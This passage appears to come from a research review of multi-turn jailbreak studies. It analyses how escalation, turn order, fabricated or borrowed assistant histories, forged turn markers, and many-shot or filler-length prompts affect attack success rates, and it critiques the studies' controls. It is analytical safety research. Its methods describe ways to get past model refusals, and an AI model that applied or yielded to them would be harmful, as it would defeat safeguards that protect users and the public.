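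Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, instead credited each message for the harmfulness of both the reply to it and later replies. With up to three attempts of five turns each, their attacker's ASR averaged 98.3%, compared with 86.6% for SEMA and 86.2% for TROJail.

When the attacker from Park and colleagues succeeded, it first did so on turn 1.67 on average according to one judge, compared with 3.06 for SEMA. A second judge put the averages at 1.43 and 1.56. Training by He and colleagues, by contrast, lengthened the average conversation from 2.77 turns to 3.18. The rewards may explain the difference. Park and colleagues add up the harm scores of all turns, so an attacker that gets a harmful reply on the first turn has more turns left in which to earn reward. He and colleagues reward only the outcome and penalize early refusals more heavily than later ones. The number of turns an attacker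 uses therefore partly reflects how its developers trained it, and may be larger or smaller than the target requires.

Wei and colleagues tried a similar approach with the effective horizon, retraining TROJail's attacker with less reward for messages before the horizon. Cutting that reward to 10–30% of its original size, depending on the target, raised ASR by an average of 6.9 points. Removing it completely helped in five of nine tests and hurt in four. They take this as a sign that early messages help the attacker learn what to send later, even if a replay works without them.

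That interpretation is reasonable, but the results are erratic. For the attacker trained against Qwen2.5 7B, ASR on HarmBench was 94.7% with no reward for the early messages, 85.7% with a tenth of the full reward, 95.8% with three tenths and 90.5% with all of it. It's hard to see why a gradual change in the reward would have such an effect. Some of the differences may come from chance in training. The reported error ranges don't cover this because they describe repeated evaluations. Training several attackers at each setting would show how much of the 6.9 points is due to chance. Wei and colleagues also found that a defense could learn roughly as well when later turns contributed little or nothing to its reward.

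### Attacks with no shared history

An attacker can remove all history by sending every message in a new conversation. The target then has no earlier turns in its context, and only the attacker keeps a record of the earlier exchanges.

Rayhan and Jahan (2026), in *Transient Turn Injection*, tested such an attack on 13 models, most of them now old. A language model rewrote each of 50 harmful requests over up to ten separate sessions, based on the target's earlier replies. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2% (1 of 50) for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 40% (20 of 50) for two Gemini models.

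Rayhan and Jahan also compared their attack with PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly improves a jailbreak message. Their attack did better on every model, for example by 34% to 4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe PAIR as relying on the target's memory of the conversation, which would make this a comparison between attacks with and without history. But when He and colleagues ran PAIR, the target could not see its earlier attempts. If that was also true here, neither attack used shared history, and the difference must come from something else, such as the wording or the number of attempts.

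Rayhan and Jahan also describe the new attack inconsistently, writing in one place that the attacker sees only the target's last reply and in another that it sees the whole exchange. This matters because an attacker that sees the whole exchange can restate what it learned in each new message. The experiment does show that an attack over several steps can sometimes succeed when the target has no history of the conversation. To measure what history adds, the researchers would need to run the same attacker in one continuous conversation with the same number of messages.

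Session-splitting attacks, as Li and colleagues define them in *SoK*, give each session only a harmless-looking part of the task, and the attacker combines the answers to get the prohibited content. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a version in which one program breaks the task into parts, the target answers each part, and the attacker works out the rest from the answers. The attacker doesn't need to disguise the questions, because each one is harmless by itself.

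In the library, this reader would ask about the inheritance on Monday, the alibis on Tuesday and the weapon on Wednesday, each in a new conversation, and then work out the murderer at home without the assistant ever giving away the ending. An attack like this avoids refusal without weakening it. A model could refuse every harmful request it recognized, however long the conversation, and still answer all of this reader's questions. The attack's success therefore isn't evidence that history is unimportant in an ordinary multi-turn jailbreak, where the target eventually gives the prohibited answer.

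## Experiments that change the order of turns

Deleting turns can show which parts of a conversation an attack needs, but it also shortens the history. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues tested the accumulation and organization hypotheses by changing the arrangement of turns instead. One experiment varied what the attacker asked, and the other varied the order of the questions. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any reply within the turn limit scored at least 4.

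### Escalating or asking again

The first experiment used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and three kinds of attack. The direct attack was a single message requesting the prohibited content. The persistent attack repeated the request after each refusal, with slight rephrasing, up to ten times in the same conversation. The foot-in-the-door attack began with safe, related topics and worked up to the request within ten turns.

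| Target | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |
| Average | 23.5% | 27.3% | 73.3% |

Persistence added two to six percentage points, while escalation added about 40 to 60. Li and colleagues conclude that organizing the content helps beyond the effect of sending more messages. Their comparison is fairer than AutoAdv's because both multi-turn attacks had up to ten turns to succeed.

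The scoring still favors escalation somewhat. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng and colleagues looked at foot-in-the-door conversations that had produced a harmful answer at some point. Depending on the test set and judge, 26.5% to 37.5% of them ended with a reply that the same judge didn't count as a jailbreak. If similar rates held here, scoring only the last reply would lower the 71% on GPT-4o to between 44% and 52%, still far above 18%.

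The choice of judge could matter more, since foot-in-the-door lost most of its measured success in the MT-JailBench study when three judges had to agree. A stricter rule would presumably lower the score for persistence too, but perhaps by less, since a reply to a plain harmful request is less likely to go off topic.

The bigger problem is that persistence fills the history with refusals. Refusals tend to be short, so ten of them probably add much less text than ten answers, and the experiment matches the number of turns better than the amount of context. Earlier refusals may also make the next one more likely. In the STAR study, Li and colleagues inserted a refusal at different points in a history and kept the final request the same. Compliance fell wherever they put it. It fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene, and a persistent attacker who keeps failing has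 refusals in both places.

However, the effect of a refusal varies between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about types of institutions, such as which type best fits a given accusation. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject significantly lowered compliance on five models, by 12 to 31 percentage points. It raised compliance on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 17 and 11 points.

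Those questions asked only for an opinion. Jordan also tested requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused, most of which sought something usable, such as instructions or code. Each request followed a larger version of itself, which the model would usually refuse. This didn't significantly raise compliance with the smaller request on any of the six models. So for requests like those in a jailbreak, earlier refusals seem unlikely to help the attacker and may hurt.

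*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a different kind of persistence was effective. A simulated adversarial user kept talking to models that had initially refused, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to roughly 45% by depth 11 in the conversation. That figure covers only the replies at that depth, not the chance of getting at least one unsafe reply across several attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the fall. But for much of the later conversation, at least about half of the user's messages were safe, so the user was doing more than repeating a prohibited request. The results are consistent with conversation history weakening the models' safety, but according to the paper, they don't establish accumulated context as the only cause.

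A better control for the number of attempts would send each rephrasing in a new conversation. If direct requests to GPT-4o succeed 12% of the time, ten independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%, almost exactly the rate escalation achieved. The same calculation gives 98% for Llama 3, nearly 100% for DeepSeek-V3 and 40% for Llama 3.3 70B. These are upper limits, because real requests vary in difficulty, but we can't infer from persistence in a single conversation how often ten fresh tries would have succeeded.

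### Rising, repeated and random order

The second experiment used MRCJ, an attack that asks a series of auxiliary questions before the harmful request. Each question carries a label for how harmful it is. Li and colleagues arranged the questions in three ways, with the same number of turns:

- Rising order moves from the least to the most harmful level.
- Low-level repetition uses only mildly harmful questions throughout.
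- Random order uses the same range of levels as rising order, but mixes them up.

They tested 50 final requests on seven open models.

| Target | Rising order | Low-level repetition | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
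| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

Rising order was never worse than repetition or random order, but it was better than both on only four of the seven models. It tied with repetition on the two Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral.

The averages also depend heavily on Vicuna. Without the two Vicuna versions, the averages are 86% for rising order, 69% for repetition and 74% for random order. The advantage of rising over random order shrinks from 29 points to 12, and random order moves ahead of repetition. Among the remaining five models, only Llama 3 has a gap between rising and random order that is clearly too large to be due to chance with 50 requests.

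Even on Vicuna, random order didn't usually cause refusals. Under random order, attacks on Vicuna 7B had an average harmfulness score of 3.26 out of 5, although only 24% succeeded. Even if every success had scored 5, the failures must have averaged at least 2.7, and a failure can score no more than 3. The same calculation gives at least 2.9 for Vicuna 13B. Most of the failures were therefore just below the threshold for success, and a slightly lower threshold would have greatly reduced the effect of order.

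Rising order and repetition probably tied on Vicuna because both begin with a mild question and the attack often succeeds at that first step, before they can diverge much. In a related test with the same attack, a gradual rise reached an ASR of 98% on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Vicuna 13B at the first step. Random order may begin with a harsher question. This fits He and colleagues' suggestion that a message can trigger a refusal early in a conversation and work later, but it could also mean that only the opening matters.

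Low-level repetition did surprisingly well. Li and colleagues also report how much each schedule raised the ASR, and subtracting this gain from the final rate gives an average starting ASR of 13% for both rising order and repetition. Repetition raised it to 77% and rising order to 89%, so repetition achieved about 85% of the gain from rising order without any escalation.

This result suggests that escalation contributed less than having several preliminary questions did. It doesn't establish the accumulation hypothesis, because the repeated questions were mildly harmful, not unrelated filler. The remaining 12 points could come from either the order or the content, since repetition leaves out the more harmful questions.

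Only the comparison between rising and random order keeps the mix of harm levels fixed. Even there, Li and colleagues sampled the questions randomly, so the two schedules may contain different ones, and changing the order also changes the target's replies. All seven targets, like the four in the first experiment, date from 2024 or earlier. The results support Li and colleagues' finding that organization makes some contribution in these attacks, but the size of that contribution is very uncertain, and the results may not apply to current models.

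### Shuffling the same scenes

The STAR study tests order more directly. Li and colleagues shuffled the scenes of a role-play without changing their text, then sent the same final request. Compliance, averaged over three random orders, fell substantially. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on the path of the conversation and not on its content.

This is good evidence that the arrangement of a fixed text can matter, but the conclusion goes too far. In the same experiments, cutting each scene to 30% or 50% of its length while keeping the order also reduced compliance, so the content or its amount mattered too. Shuffling also makes a story incoherent. In the paper's illustration, the scene in which an expert continues working with access to a database comes before the one in which a researcher first examines the network. The target might comply less because the escalation is gone,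 or because the final request no longer follows from the story.

Shuffling questions that make sense in any order could help separate these explanations. The library reader could ask about three suspects' money troubles, with no question relying on an earlier one. If shuffling such questions had no effect but shuffling a story did, coherence would be the more likely cause. Paraphrasing the scenes in their original order would also help, because any change may weaken the history an attack has built up.

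### The pace of escalation

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues tested the pace of escalation by comparing seven schedules for MRCJ that all raised the harm level by the same total over four steps. One schedule raised it evenly. The others paused at one step and made up for it with a double increase at another. No schedule ever lowered the harm level, so the comparison doesn't test whether escalation is necessary.

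The even schedule had the highest average ASR at the last step, 90%, compared with 71% to 85% for the uneven ones. But the best schedule varied between models. Two of the uneven schedules paused at the second step and differed only in whether the double increase came third or last. On Llama 3, the ASR was 20% when it came third and 96% when it came last. On Qwen2, the ASR was 74% when it came third and 28% when it came last.

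Li and colleagues suggest that a late jump works on some models because the conversation stays mild for longer and is less likely to trigger an early refusal. A greater number of attempts can't explain the result on Llama 3, where the more successful schedule used 130 exchanges with the target and the less successful one used 625. It might explain the result on Qwen2, where the more successful schedule also used about three times as many exchanges.

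Such large reversals could reflect real differences between models or the particular questions used at each step. The even schedule appears to be the same as rising order in the earlier experiment, yet its ASR was 74% there and 96% here on ChatGLM, and 82% and 68% on Llama 3. If repeating a schedule can change the ASR by 14 to 22 points, small differences between schedules mean little. Choosing the best of seven schedules for each model after seeing the results also guarantees that some will look well matched by luck. A fair test would choose a schedule using one set of requests, then try it on another set with newly drawn questions.

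### Reasoning chains and replanning

Organization can also mean how an attack connects its questions. ActorAttack builds a chain of reasoning toward its goal from each person or thing it starts with. Li and colleagues tested the starting points and the chains separately on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Going from one starting point to five raised the ASR, with diminishing returns. Removing the chains while keeping three starting points lowered the ASR substantially on all three models.

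The gain from more starting points looks much like the gain from more attempts, since success with any of them counts. The loss from removing the chains is more relevant to how the questions are organized, because it suggests that the attack benefits from connecting related questions rather than just asking them. But an attacker without the chains will also write different questions, perhaps less effective ones, so this comparison doesn't test order with the content held fixed.

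Li and colleagues also varied how X-Teaming chooses its plan, with seven turns and the same number of retries in every version. The first version followed a single plan, the second chose among several plans using the judge's scores, and in the third a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do. Their average ASRs on four models were 51%, 60% and 74%. Comparing the second and third versions is most informative, because both had several plans available. The difference suggests that an attacker benefits from understanding the replies as well as knowing their scores, although the third version's decision-maker may also have been more capable.

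### Unrelated turns of equal length

None of these experiments includes the most useful control, which would be an equally long history of harmless turns on an unrelated subject, with ordinary, helpful replies. It would contain neither the refusals in the persistent attack nor the mildly harmful questions in low-level repetition.

Cheng and colleagues came closest, in the small Llama 2 experiment described earlier, where two relevant questions made an attack highly successful and two unrelated ones didn't help. They also varied the number of relevant questions. The ASR was 20% with none, 73.3% with one, 87.6% with two, 90.0% with three and 83.3% with four. One relevant question thus provided most of the benefit, which is hard to explain by the length of the history. But the unrelated histories weren't matched in length to the relevant ones.

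Harmless turns can also affect compliance. In one of Jordan's conditions, the model answered a neutral factual question before being asked for an opinion on the same subject, and compliance fell on all nine models, by 4 to 35 points. Hestia, the team in the SaTML contest, had the impression that unrelated questions raised compliance. Jordan notes that the study also lacked a condition with an unrelated harmless turn.

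Current models can change their answers when the content of a history changes but its order doesn't. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations, changed a single fact in an earlier user message and kept the earlier replies and the final request identical. In one case, a garage had a clearance of 2.10 meters and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall. When the change removed the danger, Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the user's plan in 73.3% of replies, up from 3.3%, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 85.0%, up from 17.2%. The models were right to change their answers, so this isn't a jailbreak, but the same design would work for testing jailbreaks.

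In the library, the experiment would need four groups of readers. The first would ask only who the murderer is. Before asking that, the second would ask four questions that move steadily closer to the solution, the third would ask the same four in a random order, and the fourth would have an equally long conversation about European capitals. The experimenter would use many random orders and score only the answer to the final question. If the accumulation hypothesis is right, the last three groups should do about equally well, and better than the first. If order matters, the second should beat the third. If the third beats the fourth, the subject of the earlier questions matters apart from their order.

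## Experiments that fabricate the history

Researchers can also fabricate the whole history. In the library example, the reader would give the assistant a transcript of a conversation that never happened, in which the assistant has already discussed the suspects' motives and alibis, and then ask who the murderer is. If this works as well as a real conversation, the attack needs certain text in the assistant's turns but doesn't need a live exchange.

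We would learn less if a fabricated history failed, because that wouldn't by itself show that a live exchange was necessary. The made-up replies might be too openly harmful, or the assistant might recognize that it didn't write them.

With a fabricated history, the attacker also cannot adapt during the attack, because the history is complete before the target sees any of it. But the attacker may have adapted while writing it, as in the automated search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, so an attack that sends the target a single request can depend on a long search beforehand.

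### Two ways to insert a false reply

A programmer can submit a false reply under the assistant's label, but a chat window accepts only the user's next message. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker might get around this by typing imitation turn markers into that message. If the service treats the markers as genuine, the target model receives the same tokens as it would after a real conversation. If the service treats them as ordinary text, the model receives one user message that looks like a transcript, which is much closer to flattening.

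Meng and colleagues ran their experiments through programming interfaces, so their results are evidence of how models respond to a false history, but not of how many public chat windows would let a user type one in.

Meng and colleagues tried two versions of the attack on ten models, with one attempt per request. In the first, the false history contains the beginning of an answer. In the second, a word task delays the answer and disguises its subject. On requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, the first version succeeded 90.6% of the time against Gemma 2 9B and 0% against Llama 3.1 8B. The second succeeded 28.7% of the time against Gemma and 65.4% against Llama. They suspect that Llama 3.1's developers had already trained it to resist attacks of the first kind.

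They also removed parts of the false history to see which ones mattered. Without the false earlier answer, ASR fell by 2.5 to 43 percentage points across all six tests (two versions on three models). However, they seem to have removed the attacker's follow-up too, since in it the attacker asks the target to improve on the false answer. The attack also replaces the model's standing instructions. Without this replacement, the first version's ASR against Llama 3 8B fell from 57.1% to 1.0%. In that case, the forged instructions mattered at least as much as anything in the fabricated dialogue.

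Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, used a much simpler history in their Context Compliance Attack. The attacker writes a false assistant message that discusses the prohibited subject and offers to say more, then accepts the offer in the only real message they send. Russinovich and Salem tested 18 models on 11 tasks, with five trials per task, and counted a task as a success if any trial produced the restricted content. Nearly all the models were vulnerable, and most tasks succeeded on the first trial, so the extra trials explain little of the result.

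A more serious problem is that Russinovich and Salem don't report what happened when they asked for the same things directly. The tasks ranged from making weapons to writing a profane rant about inflation, and some models might have written the rant anyway. Without that baseline, we can't calculate how much the false history increased compliance.

The two Llama 2 models they tested refused every task. But Cheng and colleagues' attack, described above, worked well on a third Llama 2 model when the earlier replies contained relevant material. The attacks differed, but an assistant's offer to help may be less effective than a substantive reply.

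### Histories from a more compliant model

An attacker can also borrow real replies from a different model. In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) produced six conversations for each harmful request by sending four scripted messages in turn to Qwen1.5-72B, the easiest to jailbreak of eight models they had compared. They kept the conversations in which Qwen had given harmful answers and presented them to other models as the other models' own history, adding a fixed final message that asked for more detail.

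Against seven targets, the attack succeeded on 81.0% to 98.3% of AdvBench requests, while direct requests succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4, a classifier and at least three of five human specialists agreed that it was. The attacker could try another borrowed history after each failure, and needed between two and three queries per success on average.

These targets took no part in the conversations that jailbroke them, so a live exchange with the target evidently wasn't necessary. The exchange with Qwen still helped produce the history. When Hao and colleagues combined the four scripted messages into one, they jailbroke Qwen on 72.1% of requests, compared with 100% when they sent them separately.

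Whether a borrowed history works as well as a real one is less clear. Hao and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would send the same four messages to each target and let it write its own replies. They did test another multi-turn attack, CFA, both live and with borrowed histories on the same targets. Calculated from their AdvBench results, CFA's average success rate was 70.1% live and 52.5% borrowed, and the borrowed version did worse on every target. But the borrowed version also used a different final message, which may have fitted the CFA conversations poorly.

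Histories made with DRA, a single-message attack, did worse still, with an average ASR of 20.1%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the targets refused because the DRA and CFA histories were obviously harmful. If so, the history must avoid triggering a refusal as well as put a harmful answer under the assistant's label. The ASR of the original attack fell to between 3.8% and 15.4% when every user message followed a short reminder to refuse harmful questions, even if they came through the conversation history.

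### Editing the target's own replies

A milder form of fabrication starts with a real conversation and edits the target's replies. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, combined two methods in an attack called GRAF. Active fabrication removes safety warnings from the target's answers and drops exchanges in which the target keeps refusing. Global refinement rewrites the attacker's remaining messages after each reply and revises messages that the target refuses. The researchers tested the methods separately and together on 50 requests from HarmBench.

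| Target | Initial plan | Fabrication only | Refinement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | 58.0% | 64.0% | 75.7% | 81.3% |

Fabrication alone raised the ASR on five of the six models. On the sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ASR fell from 70% to 68%, a difference of one request. When the attack already included refinement, adding fabrication raised the ASR on all six models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gain, from 80% to 94%, so it was not immune to edited replies.

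On average, fabrication added about six points with or without refinement, while refinement alone added almost 18. This is some evidence that adapting the attacker's messages contributed more than cleaning up the target's replies. But refinement also gives the attacker extra tries after a refusal, and Tang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of those tries from the benefit of reading the replies.

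The fabrication results fit the evidence from red-teamers and STAR that earlier refusals can hinder an attack. They don't show whether warnings have the same effect, because the experiment removed both refusals and warnings. The experiment also changed the wording of the answers, since the attacker's model gave each edited reply a new introduction and conclusion.

### Consistency, information or imitation

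Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues suggested that a model might go along with a fabricated reply to stay consistent with its apparent past conduct. Alternatively, the reply may supply facts, vocabulary or a respectable purpose that makes a harmful answer easier to write or less likely to trigger a refusal. Or the model may be imitating a pattern in which harmful questions get answers.

If consistency is the main cause, the same passage should work better when labeled as the assistant's than as the user's, and a bare agreement to help should have some effect. If information is the main cause, the label should matter little and a bare agreement shouldn't help. If imitation is the main cause, answers to other harmful questions should work too, even if they contain nothing relevant to the final request.

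*Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran several of these comparisons on eight models. A second language model reworded each harmful request, wrote a mildly harmful reply to it, and added a follow-up asking for more. The results below are averages for one fabricated dialogue per request, and count only answers that scored the maximum of 5.

| What the target received | ASR |
|---|---|
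| The reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| The request, a bare agreement and the follow-up | 40.5% |
| The request, a reply containing only an outline, and a follow-up | 73.3% |
| The request, a full false reply and the follow-up | 78.7% |
| The full false reply and the follow-up, without the request | 75.6% |
| The full dialogue in one user message, with role names as plain text | 74.6% |
| The full dialogue in one user message, without role names | 74.8% |

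Moving the false reply from the assistant's turn to the user's message lowered the average ASR by about four points. Without role names, the ASR fell by 13 points on Llama 3 8B and 10 on GPT-4o, but rose by four on QwQ 32B. The average loss is far smaller than the 61 points that ContextualJailbreak lost from flattening at its own maximum score. Miao and colleagues hadn't searched for the dialogues that worked best in one format, which makes it more likely that such selection caused much of ContextualJailbreak's larger loss.

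The bare agreement did worse than no reply at all. This counts against a simple version of the consistency explanation, in which the model complies because it has already agreed to. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the follow-ups build on the content of the earlier reply, and a bare agreement has none. The test with no reply also leaves out the follow-up, so the 30-point difference between the first and fourth rows combines the effects of the reply and the follow-up.

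The false reply mattered much more than the user message it supposedly answered, since removing that message lowered the ASR by only three points. The reply's tone seems to have mattered too. In a version that also left out the first request, Miao and colleagues had the second model reply to the original harmful request instead of the reworded one. The replies were more openly toxic, and the ASR fell from 75.6% to 60.6%. The follow-up also changed, but the result is at least consistent with what happened to the borrowed DRA histories.

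The outline worked almost as well as the full reply, so a false reply doesn't need to contain most of the answer. It may work mainly by establishing a subject and a purpose that the target accepts. When the false reply is already complete, evaluators may count a restatement of it as a new harmful answer. Hao and colleagues checked for this in their borrowed histories and found that, for AdvBench, the target's answer scored only 0.12 to 0.29 points higher than the history on a five-point scale.

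There is less evidence on imitation. Miao and colleagues also tested a method that shows the target many example exchanges about other harmful requests. It succeeded on 6.7% of requests on average, much less often than a single relevant false reply. But the examples were openly harmful, and the developers may have trained some of these models to resist them. A better test would use one false reply about an unrelated harmful subject, with the same length and tone as the relevant one.

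Comparing labels also doesn't fully separate consistency from information, because a reply moved into the user's message still sounds like the assistant's. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in the user's message, then rewrote it without the target model's characteristic style. The argument stayed the same, but the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

If style matters as much in ordinary replies, Miao and colleagues' result shows that the label has little effect of its own. It doesn't settle whether models stay consistent with text that sounds like their own past behavior or just use the information in it. To test this, an experimenter could rewrite the false reply in another form, such as a magazine article that the user quotes. If the same facts worked as well in that form, information would be the better explanation.

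### Whether models recognize replies they didn't write

A model normally has only the text of the history, so it can recognize a fabricated reply only from clues such as an unusual style or an opinion it wouldn't usually express.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models detect and resist assistant text they didn't write. They used harmless preferences, such as a choice between independent and blockbuster games, because a model might object to harmful text without noticing that someone else had written it. The researchers selected questions that a model answered consistently, then inserted assistant text that argued for the opposite choice. They measured detection by asking the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, and resistance by checking whether it moved away from the inserted choice.

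Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. Its detection rate was lowest for a complete false reply in an earlier turn, the kind most fabricated histories contain. In those cases, the model moved away from the inserted choice about a third of the time, usually without identifying the reply as someone else's.

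A style unlike the model's own mainly affected whether the model detected an inserted reply, while an uncharacteristic preference mainly affected whether it resisted the reply. A model that abandons a false reply may therefore be returning to its usual behavior without recognizing that the reply was forged.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models. When asked directly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished original turns from replacements with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An attacker has no reason to ask whether the history is genuine, so the second result is closer to what would happen in a jailbreak.

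Models can also respond differently to their own text without saying so. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about the next word when reading its own answers than another model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. They also found that this effect and a model's explicit reports of inserted text depend on different internal mechanisms.

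A model can be more certain about the next word without being more willing to comply. Authorship can also affect how models judge safety. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. This happened mostly when the model had actually produced the action. A fabricated reply written by another model could therefore influence the target less than an equally helpful reply the target wrote itself.

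Fabricated replies are usually more helpful than the target's own, because an attacker can leave out refusals and warnings. A fabricated history may therefore work better than a live conversation even if the target is more easily influenced by its own words. Cheng and colleagues compared the target's own replies with another model's, but the comparison was too small to settle this.

Borrowed histories can also contain clues unrelated to the conversation. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written those messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own. A jailbreak study could avoid many such clues by having the target model write the borrowed replies itself in separate conversations, then checking the exact text it receives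 in the final test.

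## Experiments on length alone

A fabricated history can contain hundreds of exchanges, far more than anyone would type in an ordinary conversation. Researchers have used very long prompts to find out how much an attack gains from its length rather than its content.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts many invented question-and-answer pairs into one prompt. In each pair, an assistant answers a harmful question. The attacker's real question follows the last pair. In the library example, the reader would paste in a script in which an assistant gives away the endings of 200 other novels, then ask about this one. The pairs come in random order, so the attack doesn't escalate.

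On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five pairs and worked consistently with 256. For one set of harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n pairs)] = C·n⁻ᵅ + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n pairs, and E is the average over requests. The left side gets smaller as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the left side falls as pairs are added, and K is its floor, however many pairs are used.

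Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one pair, the probability is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. It rises to 14% with 16 pairs, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. An attack that looks useless in a short test can therefore still work in a longer one.

Anil and colleagues explain the attack as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. They found similar power laws for harmless tasks. Larger models, which often learn faster from examples, also took fewer pairs to jailbreak.

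Similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same shape. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on examples of the attack followed by appropriate replies. After this training, extra pairs helped the attacker much less or not at all, but the model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before. Even if both kinds of learning share a mechanism, training can evidently suppress one without damaging the other.

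Anil and colleagues found that the content of the examples matters as well as their number, as it should if the model is learning from them. When the final request was for deceptive content, pairs about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mix of pairs from every category except deception worked as well as pairs about deception. The model seems to have needed varied examples to generalize to a new subject.

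Swapping the user and assistant labels, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer," didn't noticeably change how quickly adding pairs made the jailbreak more effective.

Every added pair also makes the prompt longer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the pairs' content, an experimenter has to fill the same space with other text.

### Filling the context with harmless or meaningless text

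In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length alone with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Their main experiments covered six open models, three from Llama and three from Qwen2.5. They excluded most commercial models because built-in safety filters would have made the results hard to interpret.

The experiments started with 50 clearly harmful requests and excluded any that models had answered when asked directly. Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with the harmful request. In most experiments the instruction was itself a jailbreak, which told the model that its usual restrictions no longer applied.

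The attack success rate often peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near 128,000 tokens. The number of pairs mattered less than the total length. At the full length, 128 long harmful pairs succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, and 2,048 short ones succeeded 80% of the time. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92% and 64%.

Harmless pairs often worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless placeholder text could raise the ASR. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor in these attacks and that the harmfulness of the filler matters little. The table shows their results for two of the models. Without filler, the ASR was about 3% on the Llama model and 10% on the Qwen model.

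| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B, about 2,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, about 128,000 | Qwen2.5 7B, about 2,000 | Qwen2.5 7B, about 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 4% | 85% | 9% | 87% |
| Harmless pairs | 90% | 33% | 8% | 71% |
| One harmful pair, repeated | 19% | 79% | 19% | 4% |
| One harmless pair, repeated | 52% | 85% | 13% | 8% |
| Essays | 21% | 15% | 10% | 68% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 95% | 14% | 18% |

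These figures support the claim that the filler needn't be harmful, but not the stronger claim that only length matters. On the Llama model, prompts of about 2,000 tokens succeeded from 4% to 90% of the time, depending on the filler, and the range was almost as wide at 128,000 tokens.

The rise near 128,000 tokens also didn't occur on every model. With harmful pairs, the ASR at that length was 14% on Qwen2.5 14B, 4% on Qwen2.5 72B and zero on the two smaller Llama models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model that Kim and colleagues could test with its filters off, the ASR peaked at 46% after four harmful pairs. With essays as filler, it peaked at 49% and then fell below 1%.

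Harmful pairs may have two opposing effects, since they demonstrate compliance but also resemble an attack that developers have trained models to resist. Kim and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. Before its chat training, the model was more vulnerable to harmful pairs than to harmless ones, and afterwards it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Comparing harmful and harmless filler may therefore understate what harmful examples teach a model.

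The choice of examples and requests matters too. On Llama 3.1 8B, 64 pairs from Kim and colleagues' standard harmful set never succeeded under the jailbreak instruction. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), 64 harmful examples succeeded 63.5% of the time on the same model, and longer prompts did not succeed more often.

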